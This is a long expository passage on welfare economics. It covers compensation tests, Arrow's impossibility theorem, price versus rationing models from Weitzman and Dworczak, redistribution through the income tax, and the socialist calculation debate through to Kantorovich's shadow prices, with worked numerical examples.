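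The third premise, that people's starting holdings are acceptable, is the most contentious. The proof holds whether Ruth baked her ten loaves or stole them. Zaman (2010), in *The Normative Foundations of Scarcity*, objects that standard models endow people with property without discussing how they got it or whether they should share it. The Pareto principle can't be used to correct unjust holdings, because taking cheese from Ruth to give to Sam makes Ruth worse off. A government that made only Pareto improvements would therefore let thieves keep what they stole. Arrow saw no reason to restrict policy in this way "unless the status quo is to be sanctified on ethical grounds".

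### The compensation test

Kaldor's test, from the blanket example, was meant for policies that hurt somebody. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. In 1939, John Hicks proposed a companion test, which a change passes if the losers could not afford to bribe the winners to give it up. According to *Ethics and Economics*, an encyclopedia article, both men thought that a change that passed such a test had made the economic pie bigger, and that politicians could decide separately how to divide it.

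In the earlier move from (6, 4) and (4, 6) to (9, 9) and (1, 1), Ruth wins and Sam loses. Ruth could then give Sam four loaves and four cheeses, which would raise each person's utility from the original 24 to 25. So the move passes Kaldor's test even if Ruth gives Sam nothing. It also passes Hicks's test, because Sam could not bribe Ruth to forgo the move and still end up better off than with (1, 1). By the same reasoning, giving Ruth everything passes both tests. Yet the total is always ten loaves and ten cheeses, so it is hard to see in what sense the pie has grown.

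Fleurbaey's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the ethical objection as a dilemma. If Ruth compensates Sam, everybody gains and the Pareto principle is enough to justify the change. If she doesn't, the fact that she could have is little comfort to him. Recommending the change without compensation requires assuming that a loss doesn't count against a policy as long as somebody could have compensated for it, and many people who accept the Pareto principle would reject that assumption.

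Kaldor's test can also contradict itself, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Consider two inefficient splits:

| | Ruth | Sam | Utilities | The same goods could instead give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split P | (6, 4) | (4, 6) | 24 and 24 | 64 and 4, from (8, 8) and (2, 2) |
| Split Q | (9, 7) | (1, 3) | 63 and 3 | 25 and 25, from (5, 5) and (5, 5) |

If we move from P to Q, Ruth could compensate Sam until both had 25, which beats 24 each, so Q is better than P. But if we move from Q to P, Sam could compensate Ruth until they had 64 and 4, which beats 63 and 3, so P is better than Q. The same reversal can occur between two efficient states if a policy changes the amount of each good and people's tastes differ. Scitovsky suggested requiring a change to pass both Kaldor's and Hicks's tests. This rules out the direct contradiction, but Fleurbaey notes that the combined test can still rank one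 state above a second and the second above a third without ranking the first above the third.

### Arrow's impossibility theorem

Arrow asked whether any rule could turn individuals' rankings of the options into one consistent social ranking. If there were such a rule, and it needed only premises as mild as the Pareto principle, an economist could find out how people rank the possible policies and calculate which is best. In the form now usual, his conditions are these:

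- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does society.
- The social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Nobody gets their way on every question regardless of what others want.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three options and two people. To prove the two-person case, let Ruth and Sam rank three policies for bread: a free price, a ration and a cash grant to the poor.

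Suppose society sides with Ruth when she prefers the free price to the ration and Sam prefers the ration. Now let Ruth rank them free price, ration, cash, and let Sam rank them ration, cash, free price. Society puts the free price above the ration, because it sides with Ruth on that pair, and the ration above cash, because both of them do. To be consistent, it must put the free price above cash. By the third condition, society must then side with Ruth whenever she prefers the free price to cash and Sam prefers cash. Arrow repeats this step for the other pairs until Ruth prevails on every pair, which the fourth condition forbids. The same argument applies if society sides with Sam on the first pair.

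So whenever the two disagree about a pair of policies, society must rank that pair as tied. Suppose Ruth again ranks the free price first, the ration second and cash third, while Sam ranks cash first, the free price second and the ration third. They disagree about cash and each of the other two policies, so cash ties with both, and the free price must then tie with the ration. But Ruth and Sam both prefer the free price to the ration, so society must too, which is a contradiction.

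Arrow treats both markets and votes as methods of combining many people's tastes, so his result is not an argument for markets over votes. Three voters with different rankings can produce majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A. The result also does not show that every social ranking is unreasonable, because Arrow says his conditions are value judgements that people could question.

People usually give up the third condition because it excludes a great deal of information. The economist Amartya Sen proposed including facts about how well off people are, which requires comparing their wellbeing. Fleurbaey describes an alternative that relies on preferences alone. Ruth and Sam both prefer Ruth's (9, 9) to Sam's (1, 1), so they agree that Ruth has the better share, and we can know this without comparing their feelings. But this supports giving Sam more only if we add that shares ought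 to be fair.

Majority rule gives a consistent ranking if everybody places the options along the same line, such as left to right, and prefers those nearer their own favourite. Whether people's preferences fit this pattern is a factual question that researchers could answer with a survey. Preferences generally don't fit it when the choice is how to divide goods among people who each want more for themselves.

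### Redistributing first and trading afterwards

The second theorem seems to answer the complaint about starting holdings. Suppose we judge that (5, 5) each is best, but Ruth has (10, 8) and Sam has (0, 2). If the government moves eight cheeses from Ruth to Sam before the market opens, they hold (10, 0) and (0, 10), and trading one for one then brings both to (5, 5) without a cap on the price of bread. Economists who advise governments to leave prices alone and help the poor with money rely on this kind of reasoning.

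The transfer has to be a lump sum, meaning that its size doesn't depend on anything people can change. A tax on earnings doesn't qualify, since people can earn less to avoid it. To tax inborn earning ability, the government would need to know that ability, which able people would have a reason to hide. Real governments mostly tax what people earn and buy, so they usually can't reach the efficient allocations described in the theorem. The advice also depends on somebody making the transfer. If nobody does, the free price leads to (9, 9) and (1, 1), and economists use models that compare prices with rationing to study whether some control on the price would then be better.

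Even with perfect transfers, somebody has to pick the allocation to aim for. Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson proposed choosing it with a "social welfare function", a formula that ranks every state of society according to some set of ethical beliefs. Hands quotes Samuelson's conclusion that without such a function it is impossible to decide which efficient point is best.

It may seem that we could just add up the utilities. But Hammitt's point about the value of an extra pound applies here too. Ruth's and Sam's utilities only record which bundles they prefer, and the square root or the logarithm of the same numbers would record that equally well. The sums, however, give three different rankings:

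| Split between Ruth and Sam | Sum of utilities | Sum of square roots | Sum of natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 9) and (1, 1) | 82 | 10 | 4.39 |
| (5, 5) and (5, 5) | 50 | 10 | 6.44 |
| (6, 4) and (4, 6) | 48 | 9.80 | 6.36 |

The unequal split comes first in one column, ties for first in another and comes last in the third, behind even the inefficient split. The economist Lionel Robbins had already denied that science could compare people's utilities. Bergson answered by taking the community's prevailing values as given, much as economists do with consumers' tastes. An economist can do that without sharing those values, but the recommendation then depends on the premise that policy ought to follow them.

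### Missing markets and the second best

Defenders of the theorems often value them most for showing how markets can fail to be efficient. Because the proof is so short, we can see which step fails when an assumption is false. Suppose a brickworks blows smoke over its neighbours. They would prefer less smoke, but nobody sells clean air, so the fact that they haven't bought it doesn't show that they can't afford it. The first step of the proof therefore fails, and some change may benefit both the neighbours and the owner. A monopolist violates a different assumption by choosing the price instead of taking it as given. An official who wants efficiency therefore knows to look for market power and for things that matter to people but have no price.

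In 1953, as the HET Website describes, Arrow extended the theory to risk by imagining markets in goods delivered only under certain conditions, such as an umbrella tomorrow if it rains. With a full set of these markets, an equilibrium would share out risk efficiently, but no economy has anything close to a full set. For example, nobody can buy insurance before birth against being born without marketable talents.

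In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition for efficiency can't be met, meeting more of the others may make things worse. Because of this result, known as the theory of the second best, the theorems don't imply that governments should make each market as competitive as they can and create the missing ones where possible.

Suppose seven builders each want one batch of bricks from a brickworks, and they would pay 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3. A batch costs 2 to make. A monopolist earns most by charging 6 and selling four batches, which gives a surplus of 22. Competition would bring the price down to 2, all seven builders would buy, and the surplus would be 28. But suppose each batch also causes 4 in smoke damage to the neighbours, and nobody can charge for smoke. Counting that damage, the surplus is 6 under monopoly and 0 under competition. Judged by surplus, breaking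 up the monopoly would be a mistake, because its high price was limiting the smoke.

Reform can still help, and we can sometimes tell which reforms would. If the damage were 1 a batch, competition would still be better, by 21 to 18. The two come out equal at a damage of 2, so an economist could tell which is better for the town by measuring the smoke damage. She would need that measurement because the welfare theorems alone give no answer once one of their assumptions has failed. The same caution applies to creating markets. Oliver Hart gave an example in 1975 in which opening one more market, while others are still missing, leaves everybody worse off.

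If the town can charge for smoke after all, it can break up the monopoly and set the charge at 4 a batch. The price of bricks will still be 6, the same four builders will buy, and the surplus will still be 6. The only difference is that the town will get the 16 the owner used to make in profit.

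## Models that compare prices with rationing

The second welfare theorem relies on lump-sum transfers that real governments can't make. Without them, rationing a scarce good might do better than pricing it. Economists have studied this possibility with formal models in which a planner picks the method that best serves a given goal. Changing the goal can change the planner's choice even when every fact in the model stays the same.

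Defenders of prices say that the people who need a good most will buy the most of it, whereas a ration gives just as much to people who hardly want it. Critics reply that prices favour people with money. Martin Weitzman (1977) thought both arguments were partly right, and in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity...* he built a model to find out when each effect is larger.

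### Weitzman's formula

Each person in the model buys a quantity *x* of the scarce good, where

*x* = *A* − *Bλp* + *ε*

The symbols have these meanings:

- *p* is the price.
- *A* is how much the average person would take if the good were free.
- *B* is how strongly purchases respond to the price.
- *λ* is the person's marginal utility of money, or how much an extra pound is worth to them. It averages 1 and is lower for the rich.
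- *ε* is the person's need for the good, compared with an average of 0.

Weitzman measures need by how much more a person buys than others with the same income. By this measure a heavy drinker has a great need for gin, so anyone who uses the model must first decide whether wanting the good amounts to needing it.

The planner's goal is to match each person's share to their need. The formula follows in five steps, in which V stands for variance, the average squared distance from the mean:

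1. Call the average supply per person *s*. The price settles where average demand equals supply, so *A* − *Bp* = *s*.
2. The ideal share is *s* + *ε*, which is what a person would buy if everyone had the same income.
3. An equal ration gives everybody *s*. It misses each person's ideal by *ε*, so its average squared miss, which Weitzman calls its loss, is V[*ε*].
4. The market gives each person *A* − *Bλp* + *ε*. This misses the ideal by *Bp*(1 − *λ*), so the loss is *B*²*p*²V[*λ*].
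5. Prices therefore do better than rations if V[*ε*] is greater than *B*²*p*²V[*λ*].

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 1 and the average supply is 6, so the price is 4. Needs are either +2 or −2. *λ* is 0.75 for the rich and 1.25 for the poor in a mildly unequal town, and 0.25 and 1.75 in a very unequal one. In both towns, the four combinations of wealth and need are equally common.

| | Ideal share | Equal ration | Market, mildly unequal town | Market, very unequal town |
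|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, high need | 8 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Rich, low need | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Poor, high need | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Poor, low need | 4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Loss | 0 | 4 | 1 | 9 |

Prices do better than rations in the first town, but rations do better in the second, where prices give 7 units to a rich person with low need and 5 to a poor person with high need.

Which method does better also depends on scarcity. If *λ* were 0.5 for the rich and 1.5 for the poor, the two methods would do equally well. Raising the average supply to 7 would then lower the price to 3 and the market's loss to 2.25, so prices would do better. Cutting the average supply to 5 would raise the price to 5 and the loss to 6.25, so rations would do better.

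Nobody can observe *λ* directly, but Weitzman showed that, if the model is right, purchase records are enough to apply the test. Prices do better when the variance of everyone's purchases is less than twice the variance among people with the same income. The variance within an income group is 4 in both towns, so the threshold is 8. The overall variance is 5 in the first town, where prices do better, and 13 in the second, where rationing does better.

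### Selling the ration

Weitzman admitted that his goal is "a violation of consumers' sovereignty and the usual welfare economics". To see why, suppose the very unequal town gives each person tickets for 6 units and lets people sell them. Tickets will trade at 4 each. The poor person with low need will sell five and the poor person with high need will sell one, while the rich buy all six. Everybody gains by their own preferences, so this is a Pareto improvement. But people end up with the same quantities as under the market, and the loss rises from 4 to 9. A planner with Weitzman's goal would therefore ban the sales, although one who accepts the Pareto principle would allow them.

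A planner who wants to maximise surplus would also prefer the market, just as such a planner would give the blanket to the rich bidder. With one person of each kind, total willingness to pay for the 24 units is about 443 under the market and 384 under the ration.

Weitzman defended his goal by pointing out that society sometimes seems to care about the distribution of a particular good for its own sake. He listed basic food and shelter, legal aid, medical assistance and education among these "natural right goods", and conceded that any line between them and other goods is somewhat arbitrary. The claim that society treats medicine this way is descriptive. To recommend rationing medicine, we also need the premise that society is right, or that policy should follow its attitudes anyway.

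The model also leaves out what happens to the money buyers pay, which Weitzman warned "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". In the example, the four people pay 96 in total. If the town divided this equally, each would get 24, enough to buy 6 units, so nobody would be worse off than with a free ration. The result would be the same as with saleable tickets. If the money went to an oil billionaire, the poor would have good reason to prefer the ration.

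In *Queues, Rations, and Market*, Raaj Kumar Sah (1987) examined who gains from each system, taking sellers' profits into account. He found that the poor do best with rations they can resell, followed by rations they can't resell, then queues, and finally an open market. This assumes that they own no part of the firms selling the good and would buy less than an average share of it at the ration price. The rich do best in an open market if they own more of the good than they consume.

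Resale can hurt some people who are neither poor nor rich, because when the poor can't sell their unused rations, they leave part of them in the shop, and others can buy more at the low official price. Sah said he was not trying to decide which system is desirable. His ranking supports a recommendation only with an added premise about whose gains matter most.

### When the planner cannot see who is poor

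Weitzman compared only two simple methods. Later economists have searched through every method a planner could use, including lotteries, taxes and menus of different prices. In *Redistribution Through Markets* (2021), Piotr Dworczak, Scott Kominers and Mohammad Akbarpour did this for a market where the planner can't see how much anyone values the good or how badly they need money. The planner wants the largest total gain after applying welfare weights and can't force anyone to take part.

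If everybody has the same weight, the competitive price is best. A 2018 draft of the paper calls equal weights a strong assumption that standard models make about social preferences. With unequal weights, the best method depends on where the inequality lies. If sellers are poorer than buyers on average, the planner should charge buyers more than sellers receive and divide the difference equally among the sellers in cash. The draft notes that, in practice, people may pose as sellers to collect the cash.

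If some sellers are much poorer than others, a planner may do best to set the price above the market level, even though more people will then want to sell than the planner needs. Suppose a town needs 10 people to sweep streets for a day. A hundred people might do it, and the lowest wages they would accept are spread evenly between 0 and 100. At a wage of 10, ten people volunteer. The town pays 100, and the sweepers gain a total of 50 over the least they would have accepted. At a wage of 12, twelve people volunteer and the town draws lots for the ten jobs. The town now pays 20 more, but the sweepers' total gain rises by only 10, to 60. The other 10 is wasted because the lottery sometimes gives a job to someone who minds the work more than a person it turns away.

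The town could instead have divided the 20 equally among all hundred people, so the higher wage is better only if money counts more than twice as much for those willing to sweep at these wages as for the hundred on average. The supplement to *Redistribution Through Markets* shows that the threshold of two doesn't depend on the even spread in this example, at least for small changes in price.

The argument works only if accepting low pay is a sign of poverty. In Northwestern University's *When inequality is significant, free markets are not necessarily the way to go* (2020), Kominers gives the example of people who kept driving for ride-hailing companies during the pandemic. Many of them probably needed the money badly, since they accepted a substantial risk for a little extra income. He adds that higher pay would raise fares, so passengers would take fewer rides and drivers would get fewer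 hours.

The same reasoning applies to buyers. In *Inequality and Market Design*, Dworczak (2024) describes a planner who sells houses at two prices. Buyers can pay the high price and be sure of a house, or enter a lottery for one at the low price. In his basic model, this can beat a single price only if people at some level of willingness to pay have an average weight more than twice the overall average. Even great inequality wouldn't justify the lottery if willingness to pay depended mostly on taste, because the planner could then infer little about a person's wealth from their choosing the cheap option. The 2018 draft concluded that rationing buyers is never best when the planner can make cash payments, but the 2021 supplement proves that it can be best when nearly all buyers get the good.

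Even when a single price is best, it usually isn't the competitive one. Suppose a good costs 4 to make and people's willingness to pay for it is spread evenly between 0 and 10. Competition would bring the price down to 4. If the planner shares the revenue equally among everyone and gives the people who buy at the best price half the average weight, that price is 6. If the buyers' weight is above average, the planner should subsidise the good.

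Dworczak's weights are inputs to the model, and they can reflect poverty, disadvantage or any other moral reason for favouring somebody. The model also assumes that selling the good is permissible. According to the 2018 draft, Iran sets a minimum price for kidneys partly because donors tend to be poor, and the model can help explain why such a floor might be a good idea. The draft also argues, against the philosopher Michael Sandel, that the proper response to inequality is to redesign markets rather than ban them. This may answer someone who objects to selling kidneys only because the sellers are poor, but not someone who thinks that nobody should sell a kidney, because the planner in the model counts only the gains of buyers and sellers.

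### Leaving redistribution to the income tax

Many economists would reply that a government worried about inequality should tax incomes and leave prices alone. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (1994) give an example in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*. Suppose high earners pay 30 per cent in income tax, and an inefficient legal rule transfers another 1 per cent of their income to the poor. The government could repeal the rule and raise the tax to 31 per cent. High earners would have the same incentive to work, and the poor would receive as much as before. Repeal would also end the waste the rule caused, and the government could use the savings to make everybody better off.

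This reply relies on a theorem from Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz's *The Design of Tax Structure* (1976). The theorem assumes that people differ only in how much they can earn, and that how they divide their after-tax income among goods doesn't depend on how much they work. The second assumption is false if, for example, people who work longer hours buy more childcare. If both assumptions hold and the income tax is the best possible, the government has no reason to tax or subsidise some goods more than others.

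Kaplow (2004), in *On the Undesirability of Commodity Taxation*, proves that the conclusion holds even if the existing income tax is a bad one:

1. Abolish the taxes and subsidies that make some goods cheap or dear compared with what they cost to produce.
2. At each level of income, change the income tax by just enough to leave people as well off as before.
3. Each amount of work now brings the same wellbeing as it did, so people work as much as they did.
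4. Nobody can still afford their old basket of goods. If they could, they would choose a different one at the new prices and be better off than before, which step 2 rules out.
5. Everybody must therefore be paying more tax in total. The government can return the extra revenue and make everyone better off.

This argument needs only the Pareto principle, a much milder value premise than a set of welfare weights. But it supports the two halves of the reform only when they are made together. If a city abolishes a bread subsidy and the national government doesn't change the income tax, the poor lose. Dworczak and his colleagues had in mind regulators like this city, which control one market and can't change taxes. Kaplow and Shavell were sceptical of a similar defence of redistribution by courts, because they doubted courts could redistribute much without legislators noticing.

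The theorem's assumption that people differ only in earning power is also doubtful. *Direct versus Indirect Taxation* (Helmuth Cremer, Pierre Pestieau and Jean-Charles Rochet, 2001) proved that taxing goods differently can be useful when people also differ in endowments that the government can't see. Differences in taste matter too. If people differed only in earning power, anyone who spent a lot on healthcare would have a high income, but in reality they may be ill.

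### Three conditions for leaving markets alone

Paweł Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design*, extended the theorem to people who differ in both earning ability and tastes. They kept the assumption that work doesn't affect how people divide their spending, and proved that the government should leave the markets for goods undistorted if three further conditions hold:

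1. When goods sell at cost, people's tastes make no difference to how much they gain from an extra pound.
2. Welfare weights depend only on earning ability and not on tastes.
3. Tastes and earning ability are statistically independent.

The proof starts by supposing that the government can see everyone's tastes. It could then treat each group of people with the same tastes as a separate society, and the original theorem would apply within each one. Under the three conditions, the best income tax is the same in all of these societies. The government therefore doesn't need to see anyone's tastes, and a single income tax with undistorted prices is best. Doligalski and his colleagues also show that this conclusion can fail if any of the conditions is false.

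The third condition is factual. If people with high earning ability also tend to like sailing more, the government can take more from them by taxing boats as well as incomes. Economists could look for this link, but it is hard to tell from purchases alone whether somebody bought a boat because they love sailing or because they are rich.

The second condition is ethical. It rules out giving a sick person more weight than a healthy one with the same earning ability, and no study of sick people could show whether that is right.

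The first condition is partly ethical, though it looks factual. Suppose two people have the same low income, but one needs expensive medical treatment and, after paying for food and rent, can afford only the most basic version. An extra pound seems to do more for her than for the healthy person, but both face the same income tax. In the economists' simplified model of this case, the government should subsidise basic treatment and tax spending above that level. A small enough subsidy is always worthwhile in this model, because halving it roughly halves the benefit to patients but quarters the waste from people who use treatment they value at less than its cost.

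It is a fact that she would spend the extra pound on treatment. But to say that the pound does more for her than for her neighbour, we have to compare their wellbeing. Hammitt's argument about the value of an extra pound implies that we can't do this from their purchases without further assumptions. Doligalski and his colleagues point out that the same mathematics would apply if she wanted a yacht instead of treatment. To avoid subsidising yachts, they suggest giving less weight to people whose overall wellbeing is already high, which is a moral position, either prioritarianism or something close to it.

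*Topping Up and Optimal Redistribution* (2026) is about a planner who controls only part of a market and can't freely redistribute cash. Consumers can always buy privately, so the planner's programme has to leave participants at least as well off as they would be without it. Doligalski and his colleagues warn that their own model isn't meant to guide policy directly, because it omits some costs of real interventions.

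Even in this model, knowing everything about the population wouldn't determine the policy. When the second or third condition fails, the best policy depends on how much more weight the government gives low earners than high earners. If it gives low earners much more weight, it should tax high earners as heavily as it can without making them stop working, and charge everybody the same price for the good. If it gives low earners only slightly more, it should tax high earners less and sell the good more cheaply to people with no earnings.

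## Proofs that an economic plan needs prices

Weitzman, Dworczak and Kaplow describe planners who control a few markets while people buy most things as usual. Some socialists have proposed planning a whole economy, with no prices for steel, flour or labour. A proof that this is impossible would rule the proposal out, since "ought" implies "can". Economists and mathematicians have proved several results that together make the strongest formal case that prices are unavoidable. But the prices in these proofs are often just numbers in a calculation, and nobody has to pay them.

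### Mises and the railway

The Austrian economist Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, imagined a society in which the community owns all the means of production, such as mines, machines and factories. People there receive coupons for consumer goods and can swap them, so one cigar might come to trade for five cigarettes, and they may even use money. But nobody ever buys or sells a machine. Now suppose the planners are thinking of building a railway. It would make some goods cheaper to transport, but it would use up labour, iron and coal, and the planners need to know whether the saving is worth the expense. Mises argued roughly as follows:

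1. Rational production means reaching given ends at the least expense.
2. In a complex economy, nobody can compare the expense of different methods without expressing all their inputs in a common unit.
3. The only adequate unit is money, and inputs have money prices only if separate owners trade them.
4. Where the community owns all the inputs, nobody trades them.
5. Therefore a socialist community can't produce rationally.

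Mises took the ends as given. His argument didn't depend on whether the state gave most to the neediest, the same to everybody, or more to those who served it well. He thought a socialist society could decide without calculation that it preferred 1,000 hectolitres of wine to 500 of oil, but would then struggle to find the most economical way to make the wine. If this argument is sound, it supports a conditional recommendation: a society that wants to reach its ends with the least waste should have markets in the means of production. Most people want to avoid waste, but somebody who values common ownership for its own sake might accept some waste to have it.

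The meaning of "least expense" is also unclear until we know whose wants count. The expense of using iron for a railway is what people would have gained from using it elsewhere. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, ask about this standard, "Useful effect for whom, as defined by whom?" Anyone who measures expense by market prices has already answered that a person's wants count according to what that person will pay.

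Mises conceded that an economy in which nothing ever changed could do without calculation, because it could keep repeating what it did when it still had prices. He thought this irrelevant in practice, since real economies always change. He also admitted that calculations in money leave out whatever has no price. Someone planning a waterworks can't include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil in the calculation, except as lost income from tourism. Mises replied that people can weigh beauty against money directly. That seems right, but it means that even perfect market prices would not settle whether to build the waterworks.

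Some socialists hoped to use hours of labour as the common unit. Mises objected with an example of two goods that each take ten hours to make. The first takes eight hours of direct work and two units of a raw material, each of which takes an hour to produce. The second takes nine hours and one unit. The two goods are equal when measured in labour, although the first uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce. Cottrell and Cockshott still defend labour accounting, provided that planners adjust output to what consumers choose.

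### Neurath and Lange

The Austrian philosopher and economist Otto Neurath rejected the idea that planners need a common unit. In a 1919 book that drew on the experience of the war economy, he argued that a fully administered economy would be "natural", keeping its accounts in tonnes and hours instead of money. Planners could then compare two complete plans, one with the railway and one without, and choose the one with the better results, much as Mises allowed them to choose between wine and oil. Mises responded that Neurath had overlooked how hard this would be, because there are countless intermediate goods and no single mind can see how all of them affect what people finally consume.

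Cottrell and Cockshott agree that Neurath's proposals did not suit peacetime, but they point out that Mises's reply is about the limits of human minds. A butterfly chooses between wing movements that use different amounts of energy and lead to different amounts of nectar, and its nervous system does this without calculating in a common unit. They suggest that computers might plan an economy in a similar way. The butterfly is weak evidence for this, because it only has to feed itself, whereas planners must serve millions of people who want different things.

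Oskar Lange, a Polish economist and a socialist, accepted that planners need prices but denied that they need private owners. Jacek Kochanowicz describes Lange's scheme of 1936–37 in his introduction to a 1990 edition of Mises's essay:

1. Consumers spend their incomes freely.
2. A Central Planning Board announces a price for every input.
3. The managers of state enterprises use whatever method is cheapest at these prices, and expand until the cost of one more unit equals its price.
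4. If an input runs short, the Board raises its price. If it piles up, the Board lowers the price.

Lange claimed that the scheme would be better than a real market because nobody would receive income from capital, so incomes would be more equal, and because long-term investment would not depend on changing moods about the future. The first reason supports the scheme only if greater equality is good.

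Historians disagree about who won. The Italian economist Enrico Barone had already shown in 1908 that a planner would need to solve the same equations that describe a competitive equilibrium. In what Cottrell and Cockshott call the standard version of the story, Lange then refuted Mises by showing how to solve them through trial and error. In a later version, which Don Lavoie tells most fully, Lange explained only how to reach equilibrium in an unchanging economy, a case Mises had exempted from the start. Hayek also objected that the managers might not follow the rules. To check on them, the state would need an army of controllers to compare each manager's choices with the available alternatives.

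Kochanowicz thinks the experience of the Soviet Union and eastern Europe proved Mises right. In a foreword to the same edition, Yuri Maltsev reports that the Soviet government set 22 million prices, and that by official statistics 234 of 277 basic consumer goods were missing from the state's distribution system. These shortages are strong evidence against Soviet planning. They are weaker evidence about Lange's scheme, in which the Board would have raised prices until the shortages ended. They hardly test Neurath's scheme, because a government that set 22 million prices was not planning purely in kind.

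### Hayek on knowledge

Hayek's essay of 1945, the source of the example about tin, gives a different reason why planners would fail. It depends less on who owns the machines than on who knows what:

1. The knowledge a society needs in order to use its resources well is scattered among many people. One person knows of a lorry about to drive home half empty, and another knows of some surplus stock.
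2. Much of this knowledge can't go into statistics, so no central board could collect it.
3. Circumstances keep changing, so society needs decisions from people who can respond quickly.
4. Society should therefore leave decisions to the people on the spot.
5. Those people also need to know how scarce things are elsewhere, and they can learn this from prices.

The argument's value premise is that society ought to use its resources well, by the standards of the people in it. The rest is mostly factual. The argument supports prices more strongly for some goods than for others, because local knowledge is probably more important in running a restaurant than in giving every child the same vaccine. It also supports prices only as a means of decentralising decisions, and would be weaker wherever people had another way of learning what is scarce.

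### A bakery's plan and its shadow prices

While Lange and Hayek were arguing, Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet mathematician unknown to both, was proving that good plans contain their own prices. Gardner (1990) recounts in *L. V. Kantorovich* that engineers from the Plywood Trust brought him a practical problem in 1937. They had eight peeling machines and five kinds of wood. Each machine was better at some kinds than others, and the engineers wanted as much peeled wood as possible in fixed proportions. Nobody had mentioned prices, but Kantorovich found that he could solve such problems by attaching a number to each product.

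A bakery with only two products shows how this works. Each day it has 100 sacks of flour and 150 hours of oven time. A batch of cake takes one sack and two hours, and a batch of bread takes one sack and one hour. The town council values a batch of cake at 3 and a batch of bread at 2. If *x* is the number of batches of cake and *y* the number of batches of bread, the bakery has to make 3*x* + 2*y* as large as possible while keeping *x* + *y* to at most 100 and 2*x* + *y* to at most 150. In a problem of this form, one of the best plans always lies at a corner of the range of possible plans, so we only need to compare the corners. Apart from baking nothing, there are three:

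| Plan | Flour used | Oven hours used | Value if cake counts 3 and bread 2 | Value if cake counts 1 and bread 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 cake, 0 bread | 75 | 150 | 225 | 75 |
| 50 cake, 50 bread | 100 | 150 | 250 | 150 |
| 0 cake, 100 bread | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |

With the council's values, the best plan is 50 batches of cake and 50 of bread, worth 250. If the bakery had one more sack of flour, it could make 49 batches of cake and 52 of bread, worth 251. With one more hour of oven time instead, it could make 51 of cake and 49 of bread, also worth 251. So flour and oven time each have a shadow price of 1.

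We can use these prices to prove that no plan is better than the plan of 50 and 50. At 1 per sack and 1 per hour, the inputs for a batch of cake are worth 3 and the inputs for a batch of bread are worth 2, the same values the council gives the products. The value of any plan therefore equals the value of the inputs it uses. All the available inputs are worth 100 + 150 = 250, so no plan can be worth more than 250, and the plan of 50 and 50 is worth exactly that.

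Now suppose the voters elect a council that counts a batch of cake as 1, while a batch of bread still counts as 2. The best plan is to make 100 batches of bread and no cake. Another sack of flour would allow one more batch of bread, so the shadow price of flour is 2. The oven is idle for 50 hours, so another hour would add nothing and the shadow price of oven time is 0. The recipes, the flour and the oven are the same as before, so the prices differ only because the goal has changed.

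The prices can change even when the plan doesn't. If the council valued cake at 5 and bread at 4, the best plan would again be 50 of each, but flour would have a shadow price of 3 and oven time a shadow price of 1. Someone who watched the bakery all day and knew its recipes still couldn't work out the shadow prices without asking how much the council valued cake and bread.

Nobody has to pay these prices. The council could give all the bread and cake away and still use the prices to make decisions. Suppose another town offers ten hours in its oven for five sacks of flour. The first council should accept, because it would gain ten hours worth 1 each and lose five sacks worth 1 each, and the value of its best plan would rise from 250 to 255. The second council should refuse, because it would give up flour worth 10 for oven time worth nothing.

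Kantorovich found his prices by trial and error, much as Lange's Board would have done. In a small example of Gardner's, one machine can peel 10 units of either of two woods, here called pine and birch. Another can peel 20 of pine or 40 of birch, and the planners want equal amounts. If the price is first set at 5 for pine and 3 for birch, the first machine creates more value by peeling pine and the second by peeling birch, which gives 10 of pine and 40 of birch. This is too little pine, so the planners raise its price to 6. The second machine now creates a value of 120 with either wood, and if it spends half its time on each, the two machines together produce 20 of pine and 20 of birch. Even at the right prices, somebody has to tell the operator to divide the time equally, because any other division would create the same value.

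Kantorovich's main insight, in Gardner's summary, is that an optimal plan is "inseparable from its prices". The proof is geometrical. The set of all possible outputs can't overlap with the set of all outputs that would be better than the best possible one. If both sets are convex, meaning that a mixture of any two members of a set also belongs to it, a straight line fits between them, and its slope gives the prices.

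If production has fixed costs, the set of possible outputs may not be convex. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) gives the example of a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk, which has a fixed cost however little the plane carries. A best plan may then exist without any prices of this kind. The second welfare theorem needs a similar convexity assumption, so fixed costs are also a problem for the theory of markets.

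For political reasons, Kantorovich later renamed his prices "objectively determined valuations". They are objective in the sense that two people with the same goal, resources and techniques should agree about them. They can also correct mistakes, and he was proud of having persuaded planners to stop treating land, water and forests as free. But a goal that suits one factory may not suit its neighbours. A railway-carriage plant in Leningrad used his method to halve its scrap metal, which left local steelworks short of the scrap they relied on. Party officials summoned Kantorovich for allegedly sabotaging the economy, but the military rescued him because it needed him for its atomic programme.

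### Where the planner's goal comes from

In the bakery problem, the council's values came from outside the mathematics. Kantorovich often avoided the issue by asking for the largest output of a "given assortment", such as three nappies for every towel. Gardner describes the plywood problem as "value free", but grants that the engineers presumably had some idea of value in mind when they chose the proportions. Shalizi objects that planners face the same difficulty when they decide how many nappies to make for each towel.

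A firm has an easier task because it can aim for profit. Shalizi argues that a whole economy can't. Profit is money, which is a claim on goods that other people produce, and there is no point in an economy maximising its claims on itself. The planners would also set the prices of consumer goods, so they would have to decide what those goods are worth before they could calculate profit.

Letting the public choose the goal is difficult too. By one estimate the Soviet Union made 12 million distinct products in 1983, and no voter could have an opinion about each of them. Citizens could vote on a summary, but officials would then have to fill in the details, which would involve further choices about what matters. A dictator, being one person, would have the same trouble. Shalizi knows of no good solution, though he doesn't claim to have proved that the problem is insoluble.

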